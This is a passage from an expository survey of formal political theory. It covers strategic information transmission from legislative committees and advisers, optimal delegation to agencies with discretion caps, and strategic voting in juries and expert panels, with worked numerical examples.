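*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) turns this kind of doubt into a formal test. Each expert has a tiny chance of misreading the state, so honest experts can disagree, and the most likely explanation is that one of the two made a mistake. If the floor can't tell which, its best response to reports of 0.4 and 0.5 is roughly the midpoint, 0.45. But a farm member who knows that the state is 0.4 then gains by reporting 0.5, since 0.45 is closer to the policy that member wants. Battaglini proves that with one policy dimension, honest reporting by both experts always fails this test, however small their biases.

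That is a strong objection to the zeros in the table, and a similar one applies to Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium. If the farm member reports 0.2 and the city member 0.1, their floor chooses 0.5, although both experts have told it that the state is low. A floor that allowed for honest mistakes would choose about 0.15, and the farm member would exaggerate here too. A careful legislature would not believe what Gilligan and Krehbiel assume, though their assumption is simpler, and it is easier to imagine a confused legislature falling back on its default than working out a punishment. The zeros are best read as a limit on what two opposed experts could provide rather than a forecast of what they would provide.

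Krehbiel's other argument is empirical. Studies of Congress had found that heterogeneous committees are more likely to receive restrictive rules, whereas in Krishna and Morgan's analysis the floor has no informational reason to impose a closed rule on them. Two points weaken this argument. Krishna and Morgan also found that full revelation is possible under a modified rule, where both members propose bills and the floor chooses between those and the status quo. That rule is restrictive too, so the studies would have to distinguish it from a closed rule. Judging by the losses in the table, Gilligan and Krehbiel's own equilibrium also favors the closed rule only when the members' biases exceed 1/8.

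The order in which experts speak also matters. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who hears two experts in turn. Full revelation is impossible after one round. Adding the second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Letting experts with opposite biases rebut each other can make full revelation possible.

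By contrast, when two experts who both want a higher subsidy report simultaneously, the floor can get them to reveal everything. It believes the lower report, so neither expert gains by exaggerating alone. Battaglini points out that this invites collusion, because the two could agree beforehand to exaggerate together. To use this method, the floor has to keep the experts from talking to each other.

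### Two experts and two dimensions

Most bills involve more than one policy dimension. Battaglini (2002) proves that full revelation is then generally possible with two experts, even if their biases are arbitrarily large.

Suppose a farm bill sets both crop subsidies and spending on soil conservation, and the floor is unsure how much of each is needed. The committee's farm member wants much larger subsidies than the floor does but agrees with it about conservation. The conservationist member wants much more conservation than the floor does but agrees with it about subsidies. The floor can ask the farm member how much conservation is needed and the conservationist how large the subsidies should be. Each member's answer then affects only the part of the bill on which that member agrees with the floor, so both tell the truth.

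The method also works when a member is biased on both issues. Suppose the farm member wants 0.2 more in subsidies than the floor and 0.1 more in conservation, while the conservationist still wants only extra conservation. The floor again asks the farm member how much conservation is needed, but it now cuts subsidies by half a unit for every unit of conservation the member reports. It asks the conservationist for the sum of the subsidy needed and half the conservation needed. The added half offsets the cut when both members are honest.

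If the farm member overstates the need for conservation by 0.1, conservation rises by 0.1, the full increase the member wants. But subsidies fall by 0.05, leaving them 0.25 below the member's ideal instead of 0.2, and the member's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.0625. Understating the need is no better. The floor lets each expert move policy only along a line at right angles to that expert's bias, and the best point on that line for the expert is the floor's ideal.

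Unlike full revelation in one dimension, this equilibrium is robust to small errors. The reports cover different aspects of the state, so any pair of them describes a possible state, and the floor never has to adopt an arbitrary belief to explain contradictory reports. With quadratic losses, the equilibrium is also robust to collusion.

It does require the two biases to point along different lines. If one member wants more of everything and the other wants less of everything in the same proportions, the problem reduces to the one-dimensional case. The floor and both experts must also know the direction of each bias, although neither expert needs to know exactly what outcome the other wants. Each expert must understand the issue the floor asks that expert about, so in the first example the farm member must be an expert on conservation. If the experts speak in turn, the first may be able to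 lie in a way that leads the second to lie too, to the benefit of both. Battaglini shows that biases at right angles are enough to rule this out.

His example is the 1977 House debate on the Clean Air Act, in which the car industry and environmental groups both knew more than the House. He quotes David Austen-Smith's account that supporters of tighter limits presented mostly evidence on health and the environment, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs. The experts divided up the issues, but the example fits the model poorly. If each side's bias lay in the issue it cared about most, then under the model the House should have asked the car industry about health and the environmentalists about jobs, but each side volunteered evidence on its own concern.

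Ambrus and Takahashi identify a further limit that arises when the set of possible policies is bounded. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini's method, the policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about military needs and the right-wing analyst about education, and gives healthcare the rest. But if the left-wing analyst says the military needs 40% of the budget and the right-wing analyst says education needs 70%, at least one report must be false. The policymaker still has to choose a response, so the problem of punishing a liar without knowing who lied returns.

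They show that full revelation is still possible if the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between possible states. It fails if the biases are large enough and point in sufficiently different directions. They also require the policymaker's response to vary smoothly when two reports are almost the same. Under that condition, full revelation is impossible in a two-dimensional set with a smooth boundary if the biases point in different directions, however small they are. Unless the biases are exactly opposed, however, the best equilibrium still conveys at least a certain amount of information, no matter how extreme the experts are.

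That weaker result is enough to support Battaglini's main point about Congress. When policy has several dimensions, a committee's preferences can be far from the floor's and the committee can still be informative, provided that someone else with a different bias also knows the subject. Many scholars had counted evidence of extreme committees against informational theories, because a very biased expert is useless in the one-dimensional model.

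### Whom to seat and whom to consult

The floor appoints its own committees, so it could avoid these difficulties by seating members who agree with it. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* raises this objection to models of heterogeneous committees and offers a different reason for seating biased members. If the committee has to get its information from a lobbyist, the floor should choose a committee the lobbyist will talk to.

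When the lobbyist's bias is small, the best committee shares that bias exactly. The lobbyist can be candid with this committee because both want the same policy and the closed rule lets the committee propose it. If the lobbyist is somewhat more biased, a committee that shared the bias would take policy too far from the floor's ideal, so the best committee's position is between the floor's and the lobbyist's. If the lobbyist's bias is large enough for the floor to prefer the open rule, the best committee is biased against the lobbyist. This committee sometimes proposes a low budget even when the lobbyist has asked for a high one. The floor knows this, so it cuts spending less sharply after a low proposal. An honest request for a low budget then hurts the lobbyist less, so the lobbyist makes such requests more often.

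The case for the sympathetic committee is fairly robust, since it rests on the familiar advantage of letting an informed party write the bill. The case for the hostile committee is less convincing. That committee helps only if its behavior is unpredictable to the lobbyist, and by just the right amount, either because it randomizes or because the lobbyist is slightly unsure what it wants.

A president or minister often faces a different choice, between a loyal but less informed adviser and a better informed one with different aims. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that consulting both can be worse than consulting only the better informed adviser, even if advice costs almost nothing.

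In this model nobody knows the state exactly. The leader has one clue, which is positive with a probability equal to the state, and each fully competent adviser has another of the same kind. With *k* clues, changing one moves the leader's best estimate by 1/(*k* + 2). An adviser gains from lying only if its bias is more than half the resulting change in the decision. If the leader consults one competent adviser, there are two clues and a lie moves the decision by 1/4, so any adviser with a bias up to 1/8 is honest. With two competent advisers there are three clues, a lie moves the decision by only 1/5, and the limit falls to 1/10. An adviser with a bias of 0.11 is therefore honest when consulted alone but dishonest when the leader also consults a second competent adviser, because each report then has less effect and a lie is less likely to move the decision further than the adviser wants.

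A less informed loyalist has a similar but smaller effect. As the expert's bias grows, the leader should first consult both advisers, then only the expert, to keep the expert honest, and finally only the loyalist.

This seems to contradict the earlier result that a second, opposed expert always helps, but the two models make different assumptions about what the experts know. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, both know the state exactly, so disagreement proves that someone has lied. Here, honest advisers often disagree because they have different clues, so the leader can't use one to check the other. Most real advice is probably closer to the second case, which is another reason to doubt that a legislature could learn the full truth by punishing disagreement.

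Migrow and colleagues illustrate the pattern with Barack Obama, who kept George W. Bush's defense secretary, Robert Gates, and with Boris Johnson, who made Dominic Cummings his most senior adviser. They argue that Cummings's presence discouraged others from giving honest advice. But their evidence is largely about conflict and dismissals. In their model, advisers lie because lying has become less risky for policy, not because they fear for their jobs. The cases show that leaders face this choice, but they don't test the model's explanation.

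Even a leader who consults only one person may do better with someone less competent. In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) consider an adviser who can withhold evidence but can't forge it, and who wants policy to stay closer to the status quo than the leader does. A career official with an inspection report is in roughly this position. Disclosure earns the adviser a reward, such as promotion or future influence. But the more competent the adviser, the more the leader trusts the evidence and the further policy moves. An adviser with a strong bias toward the status quo therefore discloses minor news to earn the reward, but withholds any news that would justify a large change.

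Suppose the state varies around the status quo with a variance of 1, and the adviser wants no change and values the reward at 1. The adviser will then disclose only if its report would move policy by less than 1. An adviser who knows the state exactly discloses 68% of the time and removes about 20% of the leader's expected loss. An adviser whose information contains as much noise as signal discloses 84% of the time and removes about 21%, so the less competent adviser is slightly more useful. The gap would be wider with a smaller reward, but with a large enough reward the leader would want the most competent adviser available.

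The leader could instead require the adviser to disclose everything. This works if the adviser already has the information, and it works best if the adviser is competent. But if the adviser decides whether to investigate, a competent one who expects to have to disclose unwelcome findings may choose not to. Denisenko and colleagues conclude that the leader should then require disclosure only from relatively incompetent advisers, even though the leader can learn the least from them.

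## Delegating decisions to agencies within limits

Instead of taking advice and deciding for itself, or voting on a committee's bill, the floor can let an agency decide. For example, Congress could let the agriculture department, which knows how bad the year is, set the farm subsidy up to a maximum. This maximum is a discretion limit, a bound that a law sets on the policies an agency may choose.

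Gehlbach (2013) explains in *Delegation* that an agency can adapt policy to changing conditions that a typical legislator is poorly equipped to follow, but its goals may differ from the legislature's. Political scientists call the resulting gap between policy and the legislature's wishes bureaucratic drift.

### The best cap

Most later work on delegation starts from Bengt Holmström's 1984 model. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, restate its benchmark case, which matches the farm example except that the floor moves first, by committing to a set of permitted subsidies. The agency, which knows the state *t*, then picks the subsidy it likes best from that set.

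With no limit, the agency always chooses *t* + *b*, and the floor loses *b*². Now suppose the law caps the subsidy at *c*. The agency still gets its ideal subsidy when the state is below *c* − *b*, and in higher states it chooses *c*. The floor's expected loss is

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

The first term comes from the states in which the agency can choose its preferred policy, and the second from those in which the cap binds. The derivative of the loss with respect to the cap is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at the best cap, *c* = 1 − *b*. The floor's loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

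At a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9, and it binds when the state is above 0.8. In those states, the subsidy ranges from 0.1 above the floor's target to 0.1 below it, and the errors average zero. As the bias grows, the cap falls and binds more often. At a bias of 1/2, the cap is 1/2, which is the subsidy the floor would choose without advice, and the agency no longer has a real choice.

The table compares the floor's expected loss under each design when the expert already knows the state.

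| Design | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Cheap talk (open rule) | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| Closed rule, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | 0.0153 | 0.0827 |
| Closed rule, more informative equilibrium | 0.0113 | 0.0483 |
| Full delegation | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.0293 |

The closed-rule figures assume a status quo of 1/2, except 0.0827, which requires a status quo between 0.2 and 0.4. At a bias of 0.1, nearly all of the gain comes from delegation itself rather than from the cap. At a bias of 0.2, the cap reduces the loss under full delegation by more than a quarter.

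### Why delegating can beat listening

In this example, the floor does better by giving a biased agency complete freedom than by hearing its advice and then deciding. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this holds generally as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

The formula for the floor's loss under cheap talk shows why. With two or more messages, its second term, *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, is at least *b*², which is the floor's entire loss under full delegation. Full delegation is therefore better whenever the expert can credibly convey any information. At a bias of 1/4 or more, cheap talk conveys nothing, but full delegation still beats deciding alone until *b*² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289. This is also the standard deviation of the state, which measures the floor's uncertainty. In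 this example, then, the floor should never listen to the expert and keep the decision, whatever the bias. Keeping the decision removes the bias on average, but it makes the expert's messages so vague that the floor loses more than it gains.

Dessein also finds cases in which the decision-maker should give control to an intermediary. If the agency's bias is 0.3, the floor loses 0.0833 by deciding alone and 0.09 by delegating fully. If the floor instead gives the decision to a minister with a bias of 0.15, the agency's aims are close enough to the minister's that the agency can send two credible messages, and the floor's loss falls to 0.0658. A cap would reduce the loss further, to 0.054, if the floor can enforce one.

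Keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. The closed rule amounts to delegation with a veto, and in the table it is worse for the floor than full delegation at both levels of bias. But the House can't let a committee enact a law by itself, so a closed rule may be as close to full delegation as it can get.

Like the closed rule, delegation requires the floor to keep a promise not to change the policy, even though the agency's choice can reveal the state and tempt the floor to do so. Antić and Iaryczower (2020), in *Beyond Delegation*, point out that work on optimal delegation assumes that the legislature can commit itself. Without commitment, the agency's choice is only advice, and Crawford and Sobel's results apply again. However, a law is a stronger commitment than a special order. To overrule the agency, Congress generally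 has to pass another law, which requires the approval of both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### When a simple cap is the best limit

The floor could permit any set of subsidies, such as 0.2, 0.5 and everything from 0.7 to 0.8. It could also ask the department for a report and promise a subsidy for each possible report. As Anesi and Seidmann recount, Melumad and Shibano (1991) showed that in the benchmark case none of these alternatives beats the simple cap, and later authors showed that randomizing doesn't help either.

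Gaps in the permitted range don't help when every state is equally likely. Suppose the law forbids subsidies between 0.4 and 0.6. A department that wants 0.45 will choose 0.4, and one that wants 0.55 will choose 0.6. The gap pushes the subsidy up as often as down, so it adds variance without reducing the average bias. If the lower states in that range were much more likely than the higher ones, the gap would mostly push subsidies down and might be worth having. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give general conditions for a continuous range to be best and show that they hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

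The case for a continuous range is weaker when there are only a few possible states. In Anesi and Seidmann's example, a jury may be tempted to compromise on a lesser charge when the evidence for murder is unclear. Judges rule out this compromise by instructing jurors to convict only of an offense they agree the defendant committed.

The same idea works for a subsidy. Suppose a year is either normal or disastrous, the floor's ideal subsidies are 0 and 1, and the department's bias is 0.4. If the law allows anything from 0 to 1, the department pays 0.4 in a normal year. If the law allows only 0 or 1, it pays 0, because 0 is nearer to 0.4 than 1 is, and the floor gets its ideal subsidy in both kinds of year. Anesi and Seidmann cite an observation that the US Federal Trade Commission, like other agencies, typically faces such up-or-down choices.

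With more states, the floor may have to permit a subsidy that it would never choose itself. If the state is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1 and the bias is 0.3, the best subsidies to permit are about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. The floor never wants a subsidy as high as 1.03, but if the highest option were lower, the department would choose it in the middle state too. As the number of evenly spaced states grows, Anesi and Seidmann's solution approaches Holmström's, so the choice between a cap and a short menu depends on how finely circumstances vary.

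A simple range can also be inferior when a policy's effect depends on its budget. Antić and Iaryczower study such policies, for example a bailout in which the Treasury knows more than Congress but is biased toward large firms. Congress can use the total budget to discipline the Treasury. In the best arrangement, the share for large firms is almost always below what the Treasury wants, and the total budget shrinks when the Treasury asks for a large share. In some circumstances, the bailout is smaller than Congress would choose if it knew all the facts. The smaller budget discourages the Treasury from exaggerating, which a cap on the share alone would not do.

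### How much discretion should a law grant?

Epstein and O'Halloran (1994) applied this reasoning to Congress. In their model, the legislature sets a default policy and lets the agency depart from it by up to *D* in either direction, so *D* measures the agency's discretion.

Suppose the state is uniformly distributed within *R* of its average. The best cap is then the highest possible state minus *b*, and the best level of discretion is

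*D* = *R* − *b*.

In the farm example *R* is 0.5, so *D* is 0.4 for a department with a bias of 0.1. The department should be free to choose any subsidy within 0.4 of the middling one, or from 0.1 to 0.9. The lower limit makes no difference, because this department never wants less than 0.1. If its bias were 0.2, *D* would fall to 0.3. If its bias stayed at 0.1 but the range of possible states doubled, *D* would rise to 0.9. If the bias is at least as large as *R*, the legislature should set the policy itself.

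The formula implies the model's two best-known predictions, that discretion grows with uncertainty and shrinks with disagreement. Epstein and O'Halloran later tested both on US laws.

Their 1994 article also shows that disagreement should matter less when Congress can find out what happened and propose a correction afterward. Congress will then give every agency a good deal of authority, however much the agency's preferences differ from its own. This minimum level of discretion rises with uncertainty.

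But the median legislator in Congress who grants the authority may be succeeded by one with different aims, which Epstein and O'Halloran call coalitional drift. They find that this possibility can push legislators toward either agencies with narrow powers fixed in advance or agencies with broad powers to set policy.

The legislature may not know which way an official leans. Laussel and Long (2019) analyze voters who must limit a future politician whose preferences they can't observe. The voters should set both a minimum and a maximum, with a wider range between them when the state is more uncertain.

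The prediction about uncertainty is best read as a tendency, because it depends on the distribution of states. Anesi and Seidmann show that it holds in their model when the equally likely states spread out evenly, but they give an example with three states of unequal probability in which more risk reduces the value of delegation.

### Which results survive weaker assumptions

In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) tested how much the standard results depend on assumptions such as quadratic loss, and found that surprisingly few depend on risk aversion. Quadratic loss does make the floor risk-averse, which could make delegation look like insurance, with the floor accepting a steady bias to avoid occasional large errors.

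In the farm example, full delegation can benefit the floor even if it is not risk-averse, because the agency's subsidy follows the state. Suppose the floor's loss is the size of its error instead of the square. Its loss is then *b* under full delegation and averages 1/4 if it decides alone, so it should delegate fully at any bias below 0.25, compared with 0.289 under quadratic loss. Even a floor that likes risk, with a loss equal to the square root of its error, should delegate fully at any bias below about 0.22.

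Bendor and Meirowitz found that many more results depend on the little-noticed assumption that uncertainty is the same for every policy. In the farm example, the weather adds the same amount to farm income whatever the subsidy, so an agency that knows the weather knows the effect of every possible subsidy equally well. Real legislatures often know roughly what the existing program does but much less about what a new one would do. An agency's expertise is then worth little if the legislature means to keep the existing program and a great deal if it wants to replace it. This assumption seems a more serious weakness of the standard models than quadratic loss, because it affects which decisions are worth delegating.

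### The ally principle and its exceptions

In the benchmark model, the floor's loss rises with the agency's bias until delegation stops being worthwhile. This implies the ally principle, that whoever delegates (the principal) should choose the agent whose aims are closest to its own. But the benchmark takes the agent's knowledge as given, and disagreement with the principal can be useful when an official has to work to become an expert.

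In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) model a civil service with two kinds of official. Zealots care about policy, and slackers care only about pay and effort. An official works for one period and can then try to stay for a second or leave for a better-paid job elsewhere. In the first period, the official can make the effort to become an expert on the agency's work. The legislature sees whether the official has done so and decides how much discretion to give the official in the second period. It can't pay a bonus for expertise or punish officials for bad outcomes.

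Slackers never invest in expertise, because they do not value discretion, and they leave after the first period. Zealots may invest, because they care about policy and will have wide discretion over it if they become experts and stay. They weigh the effort of learning and the higher outside wage against better-informed policy now and the chance to shape policy later. The legislature can credibly promise experts discretion because it is better off giving them some freedom. It can also credibly refuse discretion to uninformed officials, because they know no more than it does.

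The model has two possible outcomes. In one, the legislature grants no discretion, nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves. In the other, the zealots become experts, stay and move policy toward their own aims. Neutral competence, the civil-service ideal of experts who carry out the legislature's wishes without any agenda of their own, occurs in equilibrium only if zealots want exactly what the legislature wants.

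Expertise takes time to yield benefits, so officials put more effort into acquiring it when they are more likely to keep their jobs. A larger share of zealots in the population reduces this effort, because a zealot who leaves can then count on a like-minded successor to do the work.

Gailmard and Patty also note that more extreme preferences make it easier to motivate a zealot, because the alternative to expert discretion is more unpleasant. The farm example shows how this can overturn the ally principle. Suppose the floor offers the best cap to a department that has learned the state, and otherwise sets the subsidy at 1/2 itself. The most the department will pay to learn the state is then

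1/12 + *b*² − 8*b*³/3,

which is 0.083 for a department with no bias, 0.091 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.102 at a bias of 0.2. If learning costs 0.095, a department with a bias of 0.1 stays ignorant and the floor loses 0.0833. A department with a bias of 0.2 does the research, and the floor loses only 0.0293. When research is cheap enough for every department to do it, the closest ally is still the best choice.

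Gailmard and Patty's argument explains why a legislature might tolerate politicized agencies and protected jobs, but it depends heavily on the ban on bonuses. If the legislature could observe expertise and pay for it, it could motivate slackers to learn, and they would then carry out its wishes faithfully. Gailmard and Patty reply that discretion would still motivate officials to invest in expertise if nobody could observe the investment, whereas a bonus would not.

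Disagreement about facts can have a similar effect. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) considers a president who must appoint a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the right policy, which is worth 1 to each, and the minister can find out which it is at a personal cost. Suppose the president is 80% sure that the first policy is right and that learning the truth costs 0.3. A minister who shares the president's view expects to gain only 0.2 by investigating, so adopts the first policy without doing so. A minister who thinks the odds are even expects to gain 0.5, so investigates and always chooses correctly.

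In their fuller model, the minister can also choose what kind of evidence to look for, and a minister with different beliefs looks for evidence that the president would consider less useful. The best minister therefore leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. In this model, appointing such a minister typically works better than restricting the minister's options. The result also holds if the minister only makes a recommendation.

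The case for appointing a doubtful minister assumes that the president knows what each candidate believes and bears none of the burden of the investigation. It also supports only a limited departure from the ally principle, because the best minister in the fuller model is neither an opponent nor neutral.

Anesi and Seidmann challenge the related claim that a principal should prefer the more expert of two agents with the same bias. They show that at intermediate levels of bias, some less informed agent is always better, both in Holmström's model and in their own model when it has at least four states.

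For example, suppose two departments have a bias of 0.2. One knows the state exactly, and with the best cap the floor loses 0.0293. The other can tell only whether the state is above or below 1/2. If the floor permits just 1/4 and 3/4, this department chooses 1/4 when the state is low, because it then expects a state of 1/4 and wants 0.45, which is closer to 1/4 than to 3/4. It chooses 3/4 when the state is high. The floor loses only 0.0208. The floor doesn't need to delegate to get this result, because it would choose 1/4 or 3/4 itself after an honest report of "low" or "high".

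The expert department would abuse the same menu by choosing 3/4 whenever the state was above 0.3, because its finer knowledge gives it more opportunities to push policy upward. Anesi and Seidmann conclude that even if political appointees know less than career officials, a leader who picks a loyal appointee doesn't necessarily lose anything. But the amateur's ignorance has to be of the right kind, since a department that knew nothing would be useless.

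### What if the agency breaks the limit?

These calculations all assume that an agency cannot choose a policy outside the permitted range. *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (Gailmard 2001) drops this assumption and lets the agency overstep its limits at some loss to itself. In this model, agencies want overstepping to be difficult and legislators want it to be relatively easy.

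A variation on the farm example shows how this can happen. Suppose the department has a bias of 0.1 and loses 0.2 for each unit by which it exceeds the legal maximum. If the floor sets the maximum at zero, the department will exceed it by exactly *t*, because the loss from going any further would offset the gain from a higher subsidy. The floor then gets the subsidy it wants in every state. The department loses 0.11 on average, compared with 0.0027 under an unbreakable cap of 0.9. It would much prefer the unbreakable cap, because the floor would set it higher.

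Legislators can create such costs deliberately. In *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, Ambrus and Egorov (2009) study a principal who requires wasteful paperwork for certain choices. They find that the best arrangement can include this paperwork, even though it also hurts the principal because the agent must be willing to take the job. That constraint is serious in the farm example, where the department would prefer to give up the job because its loss of 0.11 is more than the 0.0933 it would lose with no authority.

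These schemes require somebody to notice when the agency exceeds the limit. A cap on a subsidy is easy to check, but many legal limits depend on facts that only the agency knows. If the law allows a large subsidy only in a bad year, the floor has to know whether the year was bad to recognize a breach. When it can't tell and nothing else deters the agency from exceeding the limit, the agency in effect has full discretion.

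Enforcing the cap matters little when the agency's preferences are close to the floor's. At a bias of 0.1, the floor's loss rises only from 0.0087 to 0.01 if the agency ignores the cap. At a bias of 0.4, the floor loses 0.0747 with an enforceable cap, 0.0833 if it decides alone and 0.16 if the agency ignores the cap. For biases between 0.289 and 1/2, the floor benefits from delegating only if the cap is enforceable.

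Occasional detection can be enough to enforce a cap if the penalty is large. With a bias of 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, the department is most tempted when the state is 1, where breaking the cap would reduce its loss by 0.04. If the floor discovers one breach in ten, the penalty has to add at least 0.4 to the department's loss. At a bias of 0.2, the penalty has to be four times as large.

The legislature can also investigate before it delegates. In Gailmard's 2001 model, a legislature that disagrees more with the agency learns more about the subject on its own and then delegates less. Disagreement therefore reduces the agency's discretion both by making drift worse for the legislature and by making the agency's expertise less necessary.

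Oversight after the fact is harder to organize when several bodies share it. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models legislative principals who can each spend resources to audit an agency, and whose findings leak to one another. Depending on the resources an audit requires, each may prefer to leave it to another, in which case they audit less than would be best for them jointly. Courts require agencies to give reasons for their rules, and a farm group or company harmed by a rule has its own motive to sue, so Congress can shift part of the oversight to the courts.

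## Voting in panels of experts

An agency with discretion may need advice of its own. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is unsure about a new drug, for example, it can ask a panel of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote. Most experts in the earlier models knew the state exactly but wanted different things. Members of a panel often want the same thing, but each has only part of the evidence, so the result depends on how well a vote combines what they know.

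### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for panels in 1785. Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five members the figure is 83.7%, with eleven it is 92.2%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows.

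By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgment when the members are usually wrong. If each of three members is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Condorcet assumed that members vote according to their own evidence and that their errors are independent. Either assumption can fail.

### When a vote makes a difference

In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that rational members may not vote according to their own evidence, even if they all want the same thing. A vote changes the result only when it is pivotal, which under majority rule means the other members are evenly split. A rational member should therefore vote as if the others were split, and take into account that a split gives some information about the evidence they have seen.

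Suppose three members are examining a drug that is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and that approving a harmful drug is as bad as rejecting a safe one. Each member has a 40% chance of finding a warning sign if the drug is harmful and a 10% chance of a false alarm if it is safe. A member who finds nothing should put the chance of harm at 40% and, on that evidence alone, would vote to approve. But if the other two vote on their own evidence and split, one of them has found a warning sign. One warning among three members raises the chance of harm to 64%, so the member who found nothing should vote to reject.

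If all three members vote on their own evidence, the panel is right 66.2% of the time. If one member ignores their evidence and always votes to reject, while the other two vote on theirs, the panel is right 72.5% of the time. These strategies form an equilibrium. The panel would be right 75.7% of the time if all three voted on their evidence and a single vote were enough to reject the drug.

Majority rule here requires two warnings when one should be enough. In Condorcet's example, by contrast, majority rule suits the evidence because yes and no are equally likely beforehand. When the other two members are split, their evidence cancels out, so the third member has good reason to vote honestly.

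### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. People usually defend the unanimity rule by saying that it protects innocent defendants, even if it lets more guilty ones go free.

Suppose a jury has three members and must be unanimous to convict. Half of all defendants are guilty, each juror's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If every juror voted according to their own evidence, the jury would convict only 2.7% of innocent defendants.

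A juror with evidence of innocence can reason, however, that their vote affects the verdict only if both of the others vote to convict. If the others are voting on their evidence, two pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, so the chance of guilt is 70%. The juror should then vote to convict too. But if every juror with evidence of innocence did this, a vote to convict would reveal nothing about a juror's evidence, and the others would have no reason to follow it.

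In equilibrium, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict with some probability *s* that makes the two options equally good:

0.3(0.7 + 0.3*s*)² = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7*s*)².

The left side is the probability, given this juror's evidence, that the defendant is guilty and both other jurors vote to convict. The right side is the same probability for an innocent defendant. The solution is *s* = 0.314, so a juror whose evidence points to innocence still votes to convict about 31% of the time. Each juror then votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.52, and the jury convicts 0.52³, or 14.1%, of innocent defendants. This is about five times as many as it would convict if jurors voted on their own evidence.

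The same calculation for larger juries gives these error rates.

| Jurors | Innocent convicted, unanimity | Guilty acquitted, unanimity | Each kind of error, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.1% | 49.9% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 20.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Very many | 22.7% | 47.0% | Close to 0 |

Unanimity protects the innocent better than majority rule when there are three jurors, but with five or more it produces more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts therefore votes as if they have, and finds many votes to convict more persuasive than two. In a jury of eleven, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict 81% of the time. Adding jurors therefore increases wrongful convictions under unanimity, a prediction that laboratory experiments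 have since tested.

The size of the effect depends on the assumption that convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If jurors want to be 90% sure before they convict, a jury of twelve under unanimity convicts only 0.5% of innocent defendants, but it acquits 86% of guilty ones. The calculation is much better support for a claim about how unanimity changes votes than for any estimate of how many innocent people real juries convict.

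*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) objected that the model leaves out two features of real trials. A jury that can't agree may produce a mistrial instead of an acquittal, and jurors talk before they vote. Coughlan found that when either feature is added to the model, jurors can have good reason to vote on their evidence under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

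To see why mistrials matter, suppose a split jury leads to a costless new trial before three jurors with fresh, independent evidence. A verdict now requires all three jurors' evidence to point the same way, so it is right 92.7% of the time. A juror with evidence of innocence now prefers to force a retrial rather than join two colleagues who favor conviction, because that conviction would have only a 70% chance of being right. However, 63% of trials end without a verdict. The example also overstates the benefit of retrials, since a second jury that hears the same witnesses will tend to make the same mistakes.

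### What discussion changes

Coughlan modeled discussion as a nonbinding straw poll held before the real vote. If all the jurors require the same strength of proof, they report their evidence honestly. Everyone then knows all the evidence and wants the same verdict, so the voting rule makes no difference. Three jurors are right 78.4% of the time under either unanimity or majority rule.

Honest reporting is harder to sustain when jurors have different standards for conviction. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005) gives an example with two cautious jurors, who will convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, and one tough juror, who will convict if at least one does. Conviction requires unanimity, and everyone knows everyone's standard. If the tough juror has evidence of innocence, reporting it affects the verdict only when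 both cautious jurors have evidence of guilt. In that case the tough juror wants a conviction, and so exaggerates, like the biased experts in the earlier models of advice, by claiming to have evidence of guilt.

Jurors can again discuss a case honestly under majority rule if they are unsure of one another's standards. By lying, a tough juror might persuade two cautious colleagues to convict when the tough juror thinks they should. But if the colleagues are also tough and their evidence points to innocence, the lie leads them to convict someone whom all three would have acquitted had they known the truth. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula implies that when evidence is 70% accurate, everyone will be honest if each colleague has a 43% to 57% chance of being cautious. At 90% accuracy, the range widens to 26% to 74%, because a juror with good evidence expects the others to have seen the same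 thing.

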